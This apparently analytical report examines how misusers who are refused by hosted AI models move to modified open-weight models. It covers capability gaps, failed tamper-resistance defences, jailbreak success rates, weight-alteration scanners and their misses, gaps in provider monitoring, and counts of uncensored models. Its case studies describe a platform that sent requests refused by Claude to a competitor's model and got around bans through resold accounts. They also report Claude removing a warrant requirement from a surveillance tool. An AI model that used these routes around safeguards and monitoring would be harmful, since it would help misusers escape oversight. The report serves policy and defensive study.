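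These numbers do not show a clear trend. AISI's range is narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, while Epoch's October estimate for GLM-5.3 is near the top of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so this does not show that the gap widened again over the summer, though it may have. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in hacking in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Kimi K3, tested later, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The leading closed models have also improved since then, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* places Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index by November.

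The real lag could be longer than all of these estimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that measure, Epoch's four months would be closer to eight. But people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open models, and if those companies run them badly, the private results exaggerate the gap.

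The lag matters to an individual user only if open-weight models can't yet do the task. Being a few months behind makes no difference to Ben, because models could write a passable scam script years ago. An attacker who needs something that only the newest hosted model can do has no open-weight substitute yet. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the safeguards. A refusal by a frontier model can therefore be very effective for about half a year, then lose most of its effect when a good enough open model comes out.

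### What a well-funded modifier gains

A wealthy attacker might try to close the gap by training an open-weight model further. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models.

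Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that had been out for nearly four months. o3 was below "High", the level of capability at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

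This is good evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve by modifying an open model, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training software and staff. It suggests that in 2025 money and expertise could not turn a mid-range open model into a frontier one. However, OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was deciding whether to release the model, and its own group reviewed the tests.

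The result also no longer shows the upper limit of what open-weight models can do. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.5, released with open weights in January 2026, scores 148.2, and Kimi K2.6, from April, scores 151.6. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have come out since. The scores' margins of error overlap, and the index measures general ability rather than skill in biology or hacking. But someone who repeated OpenAI's experiment today could start with a model that is probably about as capable as o3, which gpt-oss failed to match. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

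### Legal risk and reputation

Leaving a hosted model can reduce the legal risk for someone who intends to commit a crime. Fraud is illegal whichever model wrote the script, but a hosted provider may have a record that links the request to an account. Penalties for making or sharing modified models vary by country, and they can deter only people who think they might be detected.

Getting the tools also carries little stigma, because they are on mainstream sites. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that could be used to develop malware, citing its "educational value". A user who buys stolen access, however, has to deal with criminals and probably commits another offence.

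Companies have more to lose. If a bank's staff use a modified model and something goes wrong, the bank will struggle to justify that choice to customers or a regulator. This part of c is therefore likely to be highest for users who would have done little harm anyway.

### Pressure from the hosted side

Refusals, identity checks and prices make staying with a hosted model less attractive. In the logit model, they change how many people leave but not the displacement rate.

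A determined user can sometimes get around a refusal without leaving the hosted model. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. To stay, these attackers have to make a few more attempts and risk losing an account.

An identity check may take an honest customer only a few minutes, but it requires a misuser to attach a name to requests that could become evidence. This can deter misusers even if the hosted model would have answered all their questions. It also puts off people who value privacy but intend no misuse.

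Lower prices give users another reason to switch to open models. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI calculated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so what users pay may differ.

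These prices are for open-weight models run on someone else's servers, not on a private machine. Still, they mean that for many users the monetary part of c is negative even before counting the effect of any safeguards.

### Can developers raise the cost?

Developers have tried two main ways to make open-weight models harder to misuse. Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop later changes to the weights from undoing refusals or restoring dangerous knowledge that was removed. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it even if its refusals are removed.

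Tamper-resistant training has mostly failed in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models, then attacked them. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of the Llama models from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, and the attacks still produced average compliance of at least 0.70. Four others left compliance within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models trained as assistants. The seventh, TAR, reduced compliance from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not reduce it on the other two. A version released by TAR's inventors resisted attack a little better, but few people would choose to use it, because its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original model.

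The defences did better against a weak attack. With carefully chosen settings, one called Booster cut compliance after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Such defences may help prevent users from weakening safeguards by accident, since Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. They would not stop anyone trying to remove the safeguards, because compliance was at least 0.82 for every defence tuned this way under the full-strength attack.

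These results fit a longer pattern. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers usually break it within several hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can also reverse "unlearning", which tries to make a trained model forget a subject.

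Raising the price of removing a model's safeguards from $10 to $1,000 would not raise it for most users, because one person would pay the $1,000 and upload the modified model. To have much effect on displacement, a defence has to stop the most capable person willing to share the result, rather than the typical misuser.

Filtering training data looks more promising, because removing a model's refusals doesn't restore knowledge it never had. Casper and colleagues describe several studies in which filtering substantially reduced what models knew about biological threats. Some filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One filter needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents.

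Casper and colleagues cite the gpt-oss study as a case where filtering was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and to do little about simple behaviours, such as offensive language, or narrow scientific topics. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because the knowledge that helps an attacker exploit a flaw also helps a programmer fix it. A model can also look up information that was missing from its training. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it the relevant text. Ethayarajh also worries that a model without any dangerous knowledge might be too "naive" to detect when someone is using it for harm.

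In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues concluded that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature", and the 2026 tests of tamper resistance give no reason to change that conclusion. One problem is that, until recently, each team tested its own defence with its own attacks and scores, and other researchers later overturned some of the conclusions. Developers often don't report how much data they filtered or what the filtering cost, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another failed. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that rely on refusals, so their results don't settle whether filtering works.

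### What stops a casual misuser and a determined one

An obstacle to leaving a hosted model matters if reducing it would change what the user does. For a casual misuser, that obstacle is skill, which here means only knowing that modified models exist and bothering to set one up. A better open-weight model would not help someone who never gets that far. A determined misuser will put in the effort and can usually find the money, so the remaining obstacle is the capability lag, which matters only for tasks that open-weight models cannot yet do. For simpler tasks, nothing in the table is likely to stop them. These are judgements from the figures above, since nobody has measured the two groups separately.

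| Part of the cost | Casual misuser | Determined misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the safeguards | Nothing, with a ready-made modified model | Minutes, and perhaps tens of dollars |
| Hardware or rented computing | Little, if a small model on their own computer will do | Under $2,500 for one good card, and more for the largest models |
| Skill | Binds: they have to learn that alternatives exist and get one running | They have it, can learn it or can pay someone |
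| Damage from removal | Small, but they may not recognise a badly modified model | Small, and they can test for it |
| Capability lag | Rarely matters for simple tasks | Binds on the hardest tasks, for roughly 4 to 7 months |
| Legal and reputational risk | May deter them, even if detection is unlikely | May fall when they leave, because no provider has a record |
| Pressure from the hosted side | A single refusal may end the attempt | Refusals, identity checks and closed accounts push them out, unless jailbreaking is easier |

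## What can be monitored outside a hosted service

When users leave a hosted service, the provider can no longer monitor them or refuse their requests. The loss of monitoring may matter more to the provider, because some misuse only becomes recognisable after weeks of ordinary-looking messages.

### What a provider can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of them, scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic knows of no other company that had published such evidence. It does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account.

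In one case in May 2026, a classifier, a separate program that screens requests for dangerous biology, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further despite the block because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

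The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. This kind of displacement takes almost no effort from users, who might never learn that Claude would have refused.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays that hid users' locations, and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using new subscriptions under new identities, and Claude was helping edit the results of the chikungunya research.

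Monitoring did more to limit another researcher, who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical.

The classifiers had little effect in two cases involving toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from unsupported countries. Even a provider that can see requests has to judge their purpose. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

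### The same researcher on a local model

If the bird-flu researcher had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on a lab workstation, the model's developer would have seen nothing. The repository that supplied the file would have had a record of the download, perhaps with an account name, among a great many others. The researcher's internet provider would have seen a large transfer from the repository, but no traffic from running the model. No cloud provider or hosting service would have seen anything, because the researcher wouldn't have needed one.

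The remaining party, the employer, is best placed to monitor this use. A laboratory that manages its own computers can find the program and the model file, and could install software that records what staff type. But Anthropic describes the researcher as working in a credible institutional context, so the employer may well have approved of the research, which would give it less reason than anyone else to intervene.

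Governments could still learn about the experiments from publications, inspections or informants, as they could before AI, but they would not get the early warning that Anthropic's logs provided. The researcher might not have lost much by leaving Anthropic's service. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 are from 2025, and the best open-weight models have probably caught up with them in general ability, though they may not be as good at biology.

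According to Anthropic, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so when Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost Claude's help with the software's design, but the platform could keep operating.

### Who can see what

The table lists who could see each kind of information without breaking into the user's computer, whether or not they look at it.

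| Route | Requests | User's identity | Altered weights | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model through a work account | Provider; employer, if it keeps logs | Provider, at least as an account; employer | None involved | Provider |
| Personal account with the same provider | Provider; employer only if it monitors the device | Provider, from account and payment details | None involved | Provider |
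| Resold or stolen access | Provider; reseller | Reseller, from whatever the buyer gives it | None involved | Provider; the account's owner, through the bill |
| Commercial service running a modified model | The service | The service, from account or payment details | The service; repository, if it holds a copy | The service; its cloud provider |
| Somebody else's exposed server | Server's owner; internet providers, if the connection is unencrypted | User's internet provider | Server's owner; repository, if it holds a copy | Server's owner |
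| Modified model on a rented server | Cloud provider, but normally only by inspecting the customer's machine | Cloud provider, from billing details | Cloud provider, by the same inspection; repository, if it holds a copy | Cloud provider |
| Modified model on the user's own computer | Employer, if it manages the computer | Repository, if the user logged in to download | Employer, if it manages the computer; repository, if it holds a copy | Employer, if it manages the computer |

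A model's developer can't directly monitor use when somebody else runs the model, but it can still use indirect evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests watching for misuse of similar hosted models, monitoring modified versions that people host publicly, and sharing warnings across the industry. But people who misuse a hosted model may not resemble those who have left it. If determined misusers leave first, evidence from the hosted model will understate how serious misuse is elsewhere.

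A cloud provider can see who pays for a rented server and how long its graphics cards run, but it can't tell from these records whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A model with its refusals removed is normally the same size and needs about the same amount of computing to produce each word, so generating a scam script would produce much the same bill as generating a customer-service letter of similar length.

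An internet provider carrying traffic to an exposed Ollama server could read the requests unless the server's owner adds encryption, because Ollama does not encrypt connections itself. The user's own internet provider also knows which customer's connection the requests came from. With a hosted model, encryption normally limits an internet provider to seeing which service a customer contacted, when, and how much data passed between them.

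*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study based partly on 14 expert interviews, found that traffic to the companies that run frontier models is the most reliable place to look for AI systems operating outside human control. It also found that outsiders can observe less as AI moves from the cloud to local machines. A model that runs entirely on one computer sends no traffic to these companies. The study did not examine misuse by people, but the same limitation applies there.

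People who buy resold access to avoid scrutiny may be monitored more closely as a result. Anthropic found that resellers often save users' conversations without their knowledge and sell them to AI developers as training data. A reseller may therefore have a buyer's conversations even when the provider doesn't know who the buyer is.

A model repository can examine a modified model, but it can't see how people use it or what copies they pass between themselves. Repositories could still act as a point of control, because many people get their models from the same few sites. Gorwa and Veale, cited in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), argue that repositories would need outside analytical help to do this fairly.

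### Where a rule takes effect

In its taxonomy of controls on running AI models, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes three places where a rule against misuse can operate. Trained refusals are part of the weights. Other controls are in the software that serves the model, such as limits on which tools it may use or a sandbox (a sealed-off area where it can run code). The provider or its infrastructure can also impose controls from outside, including separate filters, limits on each account's use, and suspension.

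| Where the rule takes effect | Altered weights on a service that enforces rules | Altered weights on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | The modifier can remove it | The user can remove it |
| In the serving software | Can survive, unless the modifier also controls the software | The user can switch it off |
| At the provider or infrastructure | Can survive, unless the modifier also controls the platform | No provider is there to apply it |

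Altering a model's weights defeats only its trained refusals. Other protections, such as a host's filter, disappear when the user also runs the model. For example, a cloud company might let customers upload their own versions of a model while running a separate filter on every answer. A customer who removes the model's refusals can get it to write a scam script, but the filter may still block the script.

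Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI use, and finds that major providers already offer the technical basis for 15. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

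Someone who runs a modified model at home is its user, modifier and operator at once, so they need far fewer resources than a state to escape these controls. Ansari treats this case as a limit on the ratings, which cover commercial providers, and says the fallback is to control the hardware.

### Detecting altered weights

A filter can block an altered model's answers without revealing that anyone has altered the model. The simplest check for alterations is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file changes the hash, including harmless ones such as compressing the model to run on a smaller computer. Testers can instead send the model harmful requests and see whether it refuses, which requires no access to the weights. This takes many requests and can miss alterations, and someone could train a model to refuse the standard test questions while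 answering other harmful ones.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner that looks inside the model instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. The scanner feeds it pairs of similarly worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as a question about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse. In a model trained to refuse, the activations for the harmful prompts usually lie far from those for the harmless ones. The scanner finds the direction that runs from one group's average to the other's, then measures how far apart the groups are along it:

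separation = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts) ÷ typical spread within the groups

If the averages are 10 and 2 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4, above the scanner's pass mark of 3.5. If someone alters the model and the averages become 7 and 5, the separation falls to 1, and the scanner reports that it found no safety training. Another test compares the model with a clean copy of the original to check whether the direction between the two groups has changed and whether the separation has shifted by 20% or more.

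Messenger tested the separation measure on 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each time setting the thresholds on 13 models and classifying the one left out. The measure classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%). With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%.

The results for individual models show why the scanner makes mistakes:

- An abliterated Llama model had a separation of 3.33, just below the pass mark. The margin of 0.17 is tiny next to the uncertainty in these measurements, whose 95% confidence intervals were typically 3.4 wide.
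- An abliterated Gemma model passed with 4.54. Messenger credits the comparison with a clean copy with catching it, but its direction still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original, above the stated minimum of 0.8. On that criterion alone it would pass.
- A fine-tuned model called DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful requests, yet had a separation of 5.45 and an almost unchanged direction. Neither test caught it.
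- An official Mistral model failed with 1.39 although nobody had altered it. It complied with 95% of harmful requests, so the scanner was right that its safeguards were weak, but a failed scan is not proof of tampering.

The scanner reads a model's activations, which a chat window or API normally does not return, so whoever scans a model must have its weights and run it. This takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics card for models of this size. A repository could scan uploads, and a company could scan a model before using it. But nobody can scan a model they do not know exists, and an investigator cannot scan one they can reach only through a customer account on a commercial "uncensored" service.

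This makes the scanner more useful against accidents and deception than against displacement. It could help a bank avoid installing a modified model labelled as the original. People who upload modified models generally advertise the missing refusals, so a hosting site can find many of these models by reading their descriptions. According to Messenger, an earlier analysis by Sokhansanj identified 8,608 repositories of such models on Hugging Face.

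Developers can also mark a model before release. A watermark puts a detectable pattern in the model's output, and a fingerprint lets investigators trace modified versions to the original. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that both are harder to maintain once users control the weights. A fingerprint that survived would identify the original model but wouldn't show whether the modified version still refuses harmful requests.

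### Blind spots inside hosted services

Hosted providers do not see everything either. Some business customers have terms under which the provider does not keep their requests after answering them. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but offers customers zero data retention. Google's Vertex AI keeps these logs for 90 days, or 60 days with certain advanced models.

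Under no-retention terms, a provider can still filter a request as it arrives, but cannot look back over weeks of messages for a pattern. The chikungunya platform used a no-retention service to hide its users' requests. Anthropic seems to have spotted it because some activity happened outside that service, and after the bans the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with no-retention terms. Hospitals and law firms that want these terms for good reasons get the same protection from scrutiny.

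Reselling access can hide who is using a model from its provider. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer used it to draft an entire grant application on immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The provider could read the application, but it appeared under the reseller's account rather than the scientist's. In another case, one Iranian operator used accounts across 16 separate organisations on Claude.

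The number of banned accounts is a poor guide to the number of people using them, because people can share an account or hold several. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but many more or far fewer than 832 people might have used them. Users can also split a task among several providers, so that no provider sees enough of it to recognise its purpose.

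### The privacy case against wider monitoring

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow enough of it for effective enforcement. Anthropic's search of ordinary civilian science suggests that most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

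Stored conversations can also leak or be used for other purposes. Anthropic says that three Chinese AI developers fed their own users' conversations into Claude to generate training data, and some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company information. Governments could misuse a monitoring system too. The Malian platform included a tool for compiling intelligence dossiers on any phone number, and the operator had Claude remove the tool's warrant requirement.

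Checking requests at a hosted service is arguably less intrusive than inspecting private computers, because users already send those requests to a company. Automated filters can do most of the checking, so staff read only flagged conversations, and providers can delete logs after a fixed period. These limits reduce the intrusion, but users have to trust the provider to keep to them, and a court or government may demand the logs before they are deleted.

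Anthropic proposes giving only vetted users access to the most sensitive biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably tell beneficial from harmful research. Providers could then allow more legitimate work without relying entirely on judging each request. However, Anthropic also wants to retain data to identify misuse, and vetting itself reduces privacy. A scientist at a small or little-known institution might struggle to pass vetting. Secure hardware could in principle confirm which model is running without revealing the requests, but Ansari notes that no legal framework yet exists for requiring this in a way that protects privacy.

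The case for extending monitoring to private computers is much weaker. People could keep using the models and software they already have, so the monitoring would apply mainly to those who accepted it, and determined misusers would be the least likely to accept it.

The case for retaining logs is stronger at hosted services, since the bird-flu investigation depended on a record of the researcher's messages. But longer retention also gives customers with nothing to hide a reason to leave. A law firm that accepts 30 days of logs might buy its own hardware if the provider required a year, and the provider would then see none of its requests.

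## Counting choices that are only partly visible

When a law firm moves its AI work from a hosted model to its own hardware, the provider sees only an inactive account. It would see the same thing if the firm had switched to a competitor or stopped using AI. To calculate the displacement rate D, a researcher needs to know how much use left the hosted model because of a restriction, how much of that use went to alternatives, and what the same users would have done without the restriction. The provider can see its own traffic fall. Repositories, rival services and companies that scan the internet each see part of where users go, but no one can observe what those users would have done without the restriction.

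Most published research counts the models, copies, applications and servers available to people who leave hosted models. These are easier to count than the people, and the totals run to thousands of models and tens of millions of downloads, but they don't show how many people left.

### What researchers have counted

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a modified model, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results into original modified models, compressed copies, merges of several models, datasets and false hits. Compressed copies store a model's weights less precisely, so they take up less memory and can run on an ordinary computer. About 30% of the results were false hits. 10a Labs did not check the sorting against human judgement, so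 its error rate is unknown. Similar searches on GitHub found applications that use or recommend a modified model.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also tried to find modified models whose descriptions don't say they are modified. They collected 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets from Hugging Face and mapped which models and data each one came from. They trained a classifier on 2,436 models whose descriptions made their status clear, then used it to classify the rest based on their descriptions and the models and datasets they were related to. For example, a model trained on a dataset of toxic answers is probably modified, even if its maker says nothing about safeguards. The classifier matched the known labels 99% of the time. Because those labels also came from descriptions, the team sent 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the models they had identified as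 modified. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face by keyword and added up the downloads. The table also includes a count by WXXI News and SentinelLABS and Censys's scan of exposed Ollama servers.

| Source | What it counted | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
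| 10a Labs | Original modified models | 3,471 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | GitHub applications that use or recommend a modified model | 1,643 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without effective safeguards, including copies | 11,598 | To July 2025 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories of modified models, including copies | 8,608 | To September 2025 |
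| Sokhansanj | Downloads from those repositories | 43.1 million | To September 2025 |
| WXXI News | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | 2026 |
| SentinelLABS | Exposed Ollama servers | 175,108 | 293 days |
| SentinelLABS | Exposed servers with standard instructions to drop safeguards | At least 201 | 293 days |

Sokhansanj also tested whether modified models behave as their names suggest. Twenty of them complied with 80.0% of 50 unsafe prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Most of the 20 had no unmodified counterpart in the test, so these figures don't compare the same models before and after modification. The unmodified models also varied a lot, and one of DeepSeek's complied with 39% of the prompts. Some prompts were included as unsafe because they break Chinese rules, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty.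 Still, the gap is far too large for these problems to explain, and it agrees with the tampering tests by Hossain and colleagues.

### Why the totals differ

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a modified model. 10a Labs counts a model only if somebody deliberately removed its safeguards. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks effective ones, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has nearly 20 million downloads. It is a base model that its developer released without training it to refuse.

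This has a large effect on the download figures. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in all. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are ordinary releases by Mistral AI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. Base models can be misused, so it makes sense to include them in a list of models that will answer harmful requests, but their downloads don't show how many people wanted a model with its safeguards removed. Sokhansanj's total may also be too high, because the search terms included "roleplay", which would find models tuned for writing fiction that still refuse other requests.

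Some totals also include compressed copies. A copy may well make a model easier to use, but it does not represent an additional user. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. One producer, huihui-ai, released 192 originals that other people turned into roughly 1,800 copies. Without that producer, the average would be about 1.9. Compressed models also make up 8,647 of the 11,598 models in Lin and colleagues' total, which leaves about 2,950. Copies probably explain why WXXI News reported more abliterated models than 10a Labs found originals of every kind, although the WXXI count is also slightly later.

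Downloads seem closer to a count of people, but they can overcount or undercount users. Hugging Face does not publish the number of distinct users behind each total. Someone who runs a model on a new cloud server each day may download it each time, while someone else may download it once and pass it to ten friends. Sokhansanj had no download figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories. Lin and colleagues also found a third of their models on at least one of five other platforms. The 43.1 million downloads in Sokhansanj's study are not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

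Download counts can also give a wrong picture of which models people run. According to Sokhansanj, compressed versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which suggests that most users prefer full-size models. On the exposed servers that SentinelLABS scanned, however, 72% of the models whose format it could identify used 4-bit compression, and only 19% used the larger 16-bit format. Those servers run mostly ordinary models, so the comparison is only approximate. One likely reason for the difference is that Ollama has its own library of compressed models, whose downloads do not appear in Hugging Face's figures. Sokhansanj's 10.1% is also hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that a single account, mradermacher, had 21.5% of all downloads, because 10a Labs lists that account as the largest maker of compressed copies.

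Counting servers with an internet scan misses everyone who keeps Ollama's default setting, which blocks outside requests. Of the 175,108 hosts SentinelLABS found, it saw 36% only once, while the 13% it saw more than 100 times produced nearly 76% of all observations. Some of the briefly seen hosts may be the same machine counted again under a new address, since home internet connections often change addresses.

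The 201 servers with instructions to drop safeguards are about 0.1% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of how many would answer a harmful request. SentinelLABS could see only the instructions that a server reveals when queried, and a server running a modified model doesn't need instructions to drop safeguards.

### Why supply is a poor measure of use

Data from 10a Labs suggest that growth in the number of modified models does not show that more people are using them. People published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before the release of Heretic, Weidmann's tool for removing safeguards, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

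The number of new applications had started rising quickly well before that. Developers created about 30 a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic came out in November, so the surge in supply from Heretic can't have started the acceleration.

10a Labs links the growth to Ollama's library, which had become a convenient source of models that developers can install with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of modified models, available in Ollama's library by default, accounts for 30% of the applications.

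The timing is stronger evidence that supply was not the cause than that Ollama was. Developers were building AI applications of every kind in 2025, and coding assistants were making them easier to write, which could also explain the timing. A comparison with applications that used unmodified models over the same months would help separate these explanations.

Convenience probably matters more than the number of modified models available. Once a user has several to choose from, another hundred make it hardly any easier to leave a hosted model, unless one of them can do something the older ones can't. A simpler installation makes it easier for everyone who has not yet managed to get a modified model running.

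The number of applications doesn't measure use either. The 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of seven each. Those built on huihui-ai's models had 4,264 of these stars. Many of the others may have no user except their developer.

Researchers also disagree about what the applications are for. 10a Labs used a classifier that labelled 25% of them explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It labelled the other 75% ambiguous and none harmless, even though 16% process documents. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review the applications they found on GitHub. The reviewers judged 14 of 229, or 6%, to be built for malicious services: 11 for role-play and three for storytelling that Lin and colleagues class as "not safe for work", a label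 they also give to an application that imitates Hitler. The reviewers considered most of the applications benign. The search by 10a Labs was later and much wider, so the share of malicious applications may really have been higher. But some of the difference must come from the definitions, and neither figure shows how people use the applications.

User numbers are easier to estimate for commercial services. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on models without effective safeguards. One of them, the erotic role-play service Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users according to its own discussion server, where the holders of 183 accounts said they had paid for a subscription. If they were telling the truth, the service had at least 183 paying users, but nobody outside the company knows the total. Some subscribers may not have used a modified model, since the more expensive subscriptions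 also included GPT-4o. And some, like Carl, may never have tried a mainstream chatbot.

### Prohibited tools at work

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) treats a survey by the research firm Gartner as evidence that restrictions shift use elsewhere. Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. In 69% of their organisations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public generative AI tools.

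The 69% figure is a percentage of organisations, and it could be high even if very few employees broke the rules. Suppose every organisation had 1,000 employees, each with the same small chance of using a prohibited tool, and security leaders noticed every case. Then 69% of organisations would have at least one offender if only about one employee in 850 used such a tool. In practice leaders miss many cases, so the true share of employees is probably higher, but we can't tell from the survey by how much. The survey also combines suspicion with evidence, and some of the suspicions may be wrong.

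The prohibited tools were public ones, which presumably included mainstream chatbots with their safeguards in place. The survey therefore mostly measures employees avoiding their employer's rules and logs, not people moving to modified models. It also has no figure for use before the ban, so it cannot show whether the ban caused any of this use or employees were just continuing to use personal chatbot accounts they already had.

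### A range for the displacement rate

Even with incomplete data, researchers can work out the lowest and highest values D could take. In an invented example, a provider closes 1,000 accounts for misuse. Investigators later find 200 of the users on alternatives and establish that 300 have stopped, but they cannot trace the other 500. For simplicity, the example assumes that each account belonged to a different person, that nobody used an alternative before the closure, and that those who moved use the alternative as much as they used the hosted model.

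If all 500 untraced users stopped, 200 of the 1,000 moved and D is 20%. If all 500 moved, the total is 700 and D is 70%. With N users in all, of whom m certainly moved and u are untraced, the range is:

m / N ≤ D ≤ (m + u) / N

The width of the range is the untraced share, u/N, which is 50 percentage points here. Unlike a survey's margin of error, it does not shrink just because the sample grows. If the provider closed 100,000 accounts and investigators still could not trace half of the users, the range would be just as wide. There is also no reason to prefer the midpoint, 45%, to any other value in the range.

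The 300 who stopped would be the hardest to confirm, because people who give up leave no traces, while those who join another service may. An investigator would probably have to ask them. If investigators could not confirm that anyone had stopped, the range would be 20% to 100%.

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If the provider would keep closing accounts as long as D was below 80%, it can act on a range of 20% to 70% without tracing anyone else. If it would stop once D reached 50%, it needs a narrower range, which requires either more data or an assumption about the 500.

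| Assumption about the untraced users | D | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| They moved as often as the traced users, 200 of 500 | 40% | People who are hard to trace may differ from the rest |
| They moved at least that often | 40% to 70% | Giving up leaves no trace, so many of them may simply have stopped |
| They moved no more often than that | 20% to 40% | People who move to a private computer are also untraceable |
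| Investigators find between a third and a half of those who move | 40% to 60% | The detection rate itself may be wrong |

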